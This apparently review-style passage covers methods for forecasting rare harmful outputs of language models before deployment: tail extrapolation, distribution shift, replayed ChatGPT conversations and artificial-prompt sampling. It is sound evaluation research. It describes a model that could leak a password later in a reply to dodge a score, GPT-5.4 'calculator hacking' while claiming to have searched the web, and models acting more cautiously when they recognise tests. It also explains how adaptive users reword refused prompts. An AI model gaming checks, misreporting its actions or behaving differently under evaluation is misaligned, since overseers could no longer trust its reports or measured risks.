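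They tested this mainly in two artificial settings, each with a rare dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set usually lacked. In the password game, where a model must not reveal a password, their training cut the mean squared error about 60-fold, reducing the typical error from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterward, cut the squared error less than 6-fold. In the other setting, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, their training cut the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training to perform the task better did about as well.

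The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. After their first attempts on real toxic prompts, the models they checked answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks, so they do not count the forecast improvements from those attempts as evidence. A gentler version cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

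Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply and appear safer than it is. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password 388 times, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained model never leaked it. That is reassuring for the password game, but in other settings a developer would have to guess where the behavior might have moved. The training also requires scores for sets as large as the intended deployment, which a developer facing billions of queries does not have.

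### Statistical work that remains

Jones and colleagues suggest that later work test how well different extreme-value distributions fit for each forecast, but ten points are little data for such a test. A more flexible curve could follow a Pareto-like tail, but it would still miss a kind of query that is absent from the evaluation set. This makes another of their suggestions, modeling whether the evaluation set captures the tail, both more important and harder.

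Jones, Fithian and colleagues also want to add uncertainty estimates to the method, which currently gives a single number. An interval based on the ten scores could show the effect of noise, but it would be too narrow if the tail bends or if the sample is missing a dangerous kind of query.

Finally, Jones, Fithian and colleagues want to reduce the bias toward overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum have since derived corrections that remove the average error caused by noise when the tail is straight, either by assigning different rarities to the ten scores or by reading the line at a different point. Many forecasts for the toxic prompts were already too low, and these corrections would lower them further.

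## When deployment queries differ from evaluation queries

Even with perfect measurements and a perfectly straight tail, an evaluation set represents only the source of its queries. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment sets from a single pool of queries, so their accuracy figures apply to a deployment where only the number of queries changes.

### One model and one source of queries

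Each pool of misuse queries came from one model following one instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the system prompts for the misalignment tests. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive, meaning that no query depended on the tested model's earlier answers.

The fitted line therefore depends on both the model, which determines each query's elicitation probability, and the source of queries, which determines how often each query appears. A cautious model facing skilled attackers could produce the same line as a less cautious model facing less skilled ones. Pernice and Aranguri similarly suggest that the trend may reflect differences in how harmful a dataset's prompts are more than variation in a model's outputs in a given situation.

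The red-teaming experiment, which compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provides some evidence for this. In the example that Jones and colleagues plot, the worst-query risk rose faster with the number of queries when Sonnet wrote them, so a developer could not have used a line fitted to Haiku's queries to forecast the risk from Sonnet's.

### Drift, new tasks and adaptive users

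Some changes in use are gradual. The mix of queries shifts with the seasons, the news and the kinds of people who use the model, but most queries are still of familiar kinds. Suppose all the riskiest queries concern one topic, and that topic becomes ten times as common. A deployment of 10,000 queries then reaches as far into the tail as 100,000 did before. In the worked example, the worst-query risk for 10,000 queries would rise from 1.6% to 8%. The slope of the line would stay the same, and a developer who noticed the change could correct for it.

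New tasks are harder to correct for. When a model becomes able to run code or operate a browser, users send queries unlike any in the earlier data. The tail for these queries may have a different slope, and the old evaluation set has no data for estimating it.

Adaptive users change a query in response to the model's answers. If the model refuses a request, the user can reword it, see whether the next answer comes closer to what they want, and build on the best attempt. Each query then depends on earlier ones, so they are no longer independent draws. When users adapt in this way, the forecast can no longer use n, the number of queries, to work out how far into the tail a deployment will reach.

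For example, suppose a user writes ten variants of a query, keeps the most promising one, and does this five times. If each round reaches queries ten times rarer than the last, 50 queries get as far into the tail as 100,000 independent ones. In the worked example, the user would reach a query with an 8% elicitation probability after 50 attempts. Real users see only answers, not probabilities, so they may progress more slowly. But they may also find wordings that no number of independent draws from the original source would produce.

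Dependence between queries can also make n too high. Sending ten thousand near-copies of one failed query samples little more of the tail than sending it once. But if the query sometimes works, repeating it raises the aggregate risk. If a user publishes a query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 and others send it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is above 99%, although the worst-query risk has not changed.

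### How much the choice of queries matters

Angell and colleagues used xAI's model Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. Using importance sampling, they found that paraphrasing often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous paraphrase.

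The most extreme ratios are uncertain because a value of one in 8 million is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling, and the highest of 25 estimates is probably too high. Angell and colleagues therefore also drew 100 ordinary samples per query for 100 of the requests. The table shows how many requests produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Most dangerous paraphrase |
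|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A few paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly; one left out a customer's stated intention to trick a shop. Even so, the results suggest that an evaluation set can cover the same topics as the deployment and still have a very different tail, and that an adaptive user could gain a lot from a few rewordings.

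Schwarzer and Niekum tested a distribution shift in their password game. They drew the evaluation queries only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment queries from the other families. The squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from a factor of about 57 to about 5,200. The shift was severe, since the two sets had no family in common, and the setting was artificial, so the result doesn't indicate how large the error would be with real users.

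Training the model to be forecastable largely corrected the forecast errors caused by the shift. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on the same mismatched split, the squared error fell by a factor of 59, almost as much as it did without the shift. This training required sample queries from the deployment distribution, but not a model of how the two distributions differed. A developer who has such samples could also add them to the evaluation set, but neither approach helps with a shift that nobody has sampled.

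Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a developer cannot confirm that evaluation and deployment queries are similar enough by using two standard measures of closeness. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes. The second, the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. However small both are, the tails can be arbitrarily far apart once the deployment is large enough, because both measures are averages and a very rare kind of query barely affects an average.

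Suppose, for example, that deployment queries follow the same distribution as evaluation queries, except that one in a million is of a dangerous kind that the evaluation source never produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from evaluation to deployment is then at most about 0.000001, yet a deployment of ten million queries will include about ten of the dangerous kind. A larger evaluation set from the same source would not include them, as it could if the original set had missed them only by chance.

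### Past usage, monitoring and optimization

Jones and colleagues hope that, for many kinds of risk, "historical queries are representative of future ones". A developer could then build the evaluation set from past usage or from a small beta test before full release. They acknowledge that a beta test does not capture changes over time, that attackers may adapt to the model, and that users may find new uses for it as its capabilities grow.

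Jones, Fithian and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. Developers could use the highest elicitation probability so far to judge how close the model is to a failure, and refit the line to recent queries to estimate how long the deployment could continue at low risk. In the worked example, a developer who wants to keep the worst-query risk below 1.6% would have to act before about 10,000 queries.

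Jones and colleagues expect monitoring to be less vulnerable to distribution shifts, which is plausible for gradual drift. Monitoring helps less with sudden changes, because a new kind of query affects the fitted line only after some examples have reached the model. An adaptive user might succeed before the developer has refitted it. The developer would also have to measure elicitation probabilities for live queries, which can require many extra outputs per query.

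Instead of forecasting, developers can search for failures by optimization, either by repeatedly improving a prompt or by fine-tuning the model to bring out the behavior. Jones and colleagues argue that this can produce false positives, which are failures so rare that no user would ever trigger them, and false negatives, which are failures missed because the search covered the wrong area or stopped too early. They conclude that developers should weigh the assumptions behind the two methods against each other, since forecasts also rest on assumptions about untested queries.

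The argument about false positives is strongest for ordinary users, who are unlikely to happen to write a strange, heavily optimized prompt. It is weaker for adaptive attackers, who also optimize their prompts and may find one that would turn up only once in a trillion independent queries. For attackers, searching for such prompts gives more direct evidence than a forecast from independent queries, although a failed search does not prove that the model is safe.

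### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasting from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a new model write the next response, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools or producing disallowed sexual content. They used the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

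OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

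Some of this accuracy reflects how little changed between models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried using each behavior's GPT-5.2 rate as the forecast. Their simulation was more accurate than this for only 11 of the 20 behaviors, and it had no overall advantage on the statistical test they had chosen in advance. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the team revised them after the model's release and before looking at the results.

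The study also provides the best evidence so far on whether past queries resemble future ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period, about two months later. The model and the simulation were the same, so any difference between the two sets of responses came from the conversations. They estimate that, with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system.

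Much older conversations were also informative. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. But misbehavior rates varied from week to week within a single deployment, often by more than they changed between models. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent data available, and note that system prompt updates may explain part of the variation.

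All this evidence concerns fairly common behaviors. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 responses, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would still occur 12,500 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Given the proof about tails, we can't infer from stable rates for common behaviors that the rarest queries are stable too.

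The simulation also provides little evidence about adaptive users. The people in the replayed conversations were reacting to an older model and cannot adjust their next message to the new one. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, but they were forecasting average rates, not the success of determined attackers. They also left out temporary chats and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People planning to misuse a model may be more likely to choose those options.

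Replay could still supply better queries for the Gumbel-tail method. Williams and colleagues count bad responses, so they have nothing to extrapolate from when a behavior never appears. A developer could instead measure an elicitation probability for each replayed conversation and fit the line to the highest ones. This would make the evaluation set more realistic, but the tail might still depart from the fitted line. Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on toxic WildChat prompts even though the evaluation and deployment sets came from the same real conversations.

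### Rare events under an artificial distribution

Eshra and colleagues also point out that deployment simulation loses resolution when events become rare. Their method can measure rarer events, but only for artificial prompts. They draw 200 random numbers and use the vocabulary of a small open model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Because they specify exactly how the prompts are generated, the probability of an extreme response is well defined.

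To estimate the probability of a very long response, they start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. They then make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the response below the length of the shortest one they kept. This gives a new set of 1,000, and they repeat the process until at least a tenth of the set reaches the target length. Each round represents a tenth of the one before, so the estimate is:

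probability ≈ 0.1^(number of rounds) × share of the final set that reaches the target

Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would produce a response that reached 20,000 tokens. After three rounds, 33.5% of the final set reached that length, which gives an estimated probability of 0.0335%. This took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with the same number would be expected to find only about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%. In four comparisons on open models, the averages of repeated runs agreed with ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not check the accuracy of much smaller probabilities.

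The estimates depended heavily on which small model supplied the vocabulary for the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong responses to 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.9% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions. This method can measure rarer behaviors than deployment simulation, which uses realistic queries but cannot measure very rare behaviors, but it does so on queries that users are unlikely to send.

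### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently in use because it can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations. The model labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. Williams and colleagues found that the labels for traditional tests depended largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions.

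If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognizes a test, its elicitation probabilities will be lower in the evaluation than in use. Jones and colleagues did not test for this, so its effect on their forecasts can only be inferred. Suppose recognition made harmful answers ten times less likely on every evaluation query in the worked example. The highest of the 1,000 elicitation probabilities would then be 0.001 in the evaluation but 0.01 in use, and the tenth highest would be 0.00001 in the evaluation but 0.0001 in use. A straight line through the values in use gives a worst-query risk of 32% for 100,000 queries, but the developer's forecast would still be 8% because it relies on the evaluation values.

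Testing more queries of the same kind would not correct this error, because the model could recognize those as evaluations too. Replayed conversations should reduce it, since GPT-5.2 rarely labeled them as evaluations. However, the classification test measures whether a model can identify an evaluation when asked, and a model that can do so may not behave differently during one.
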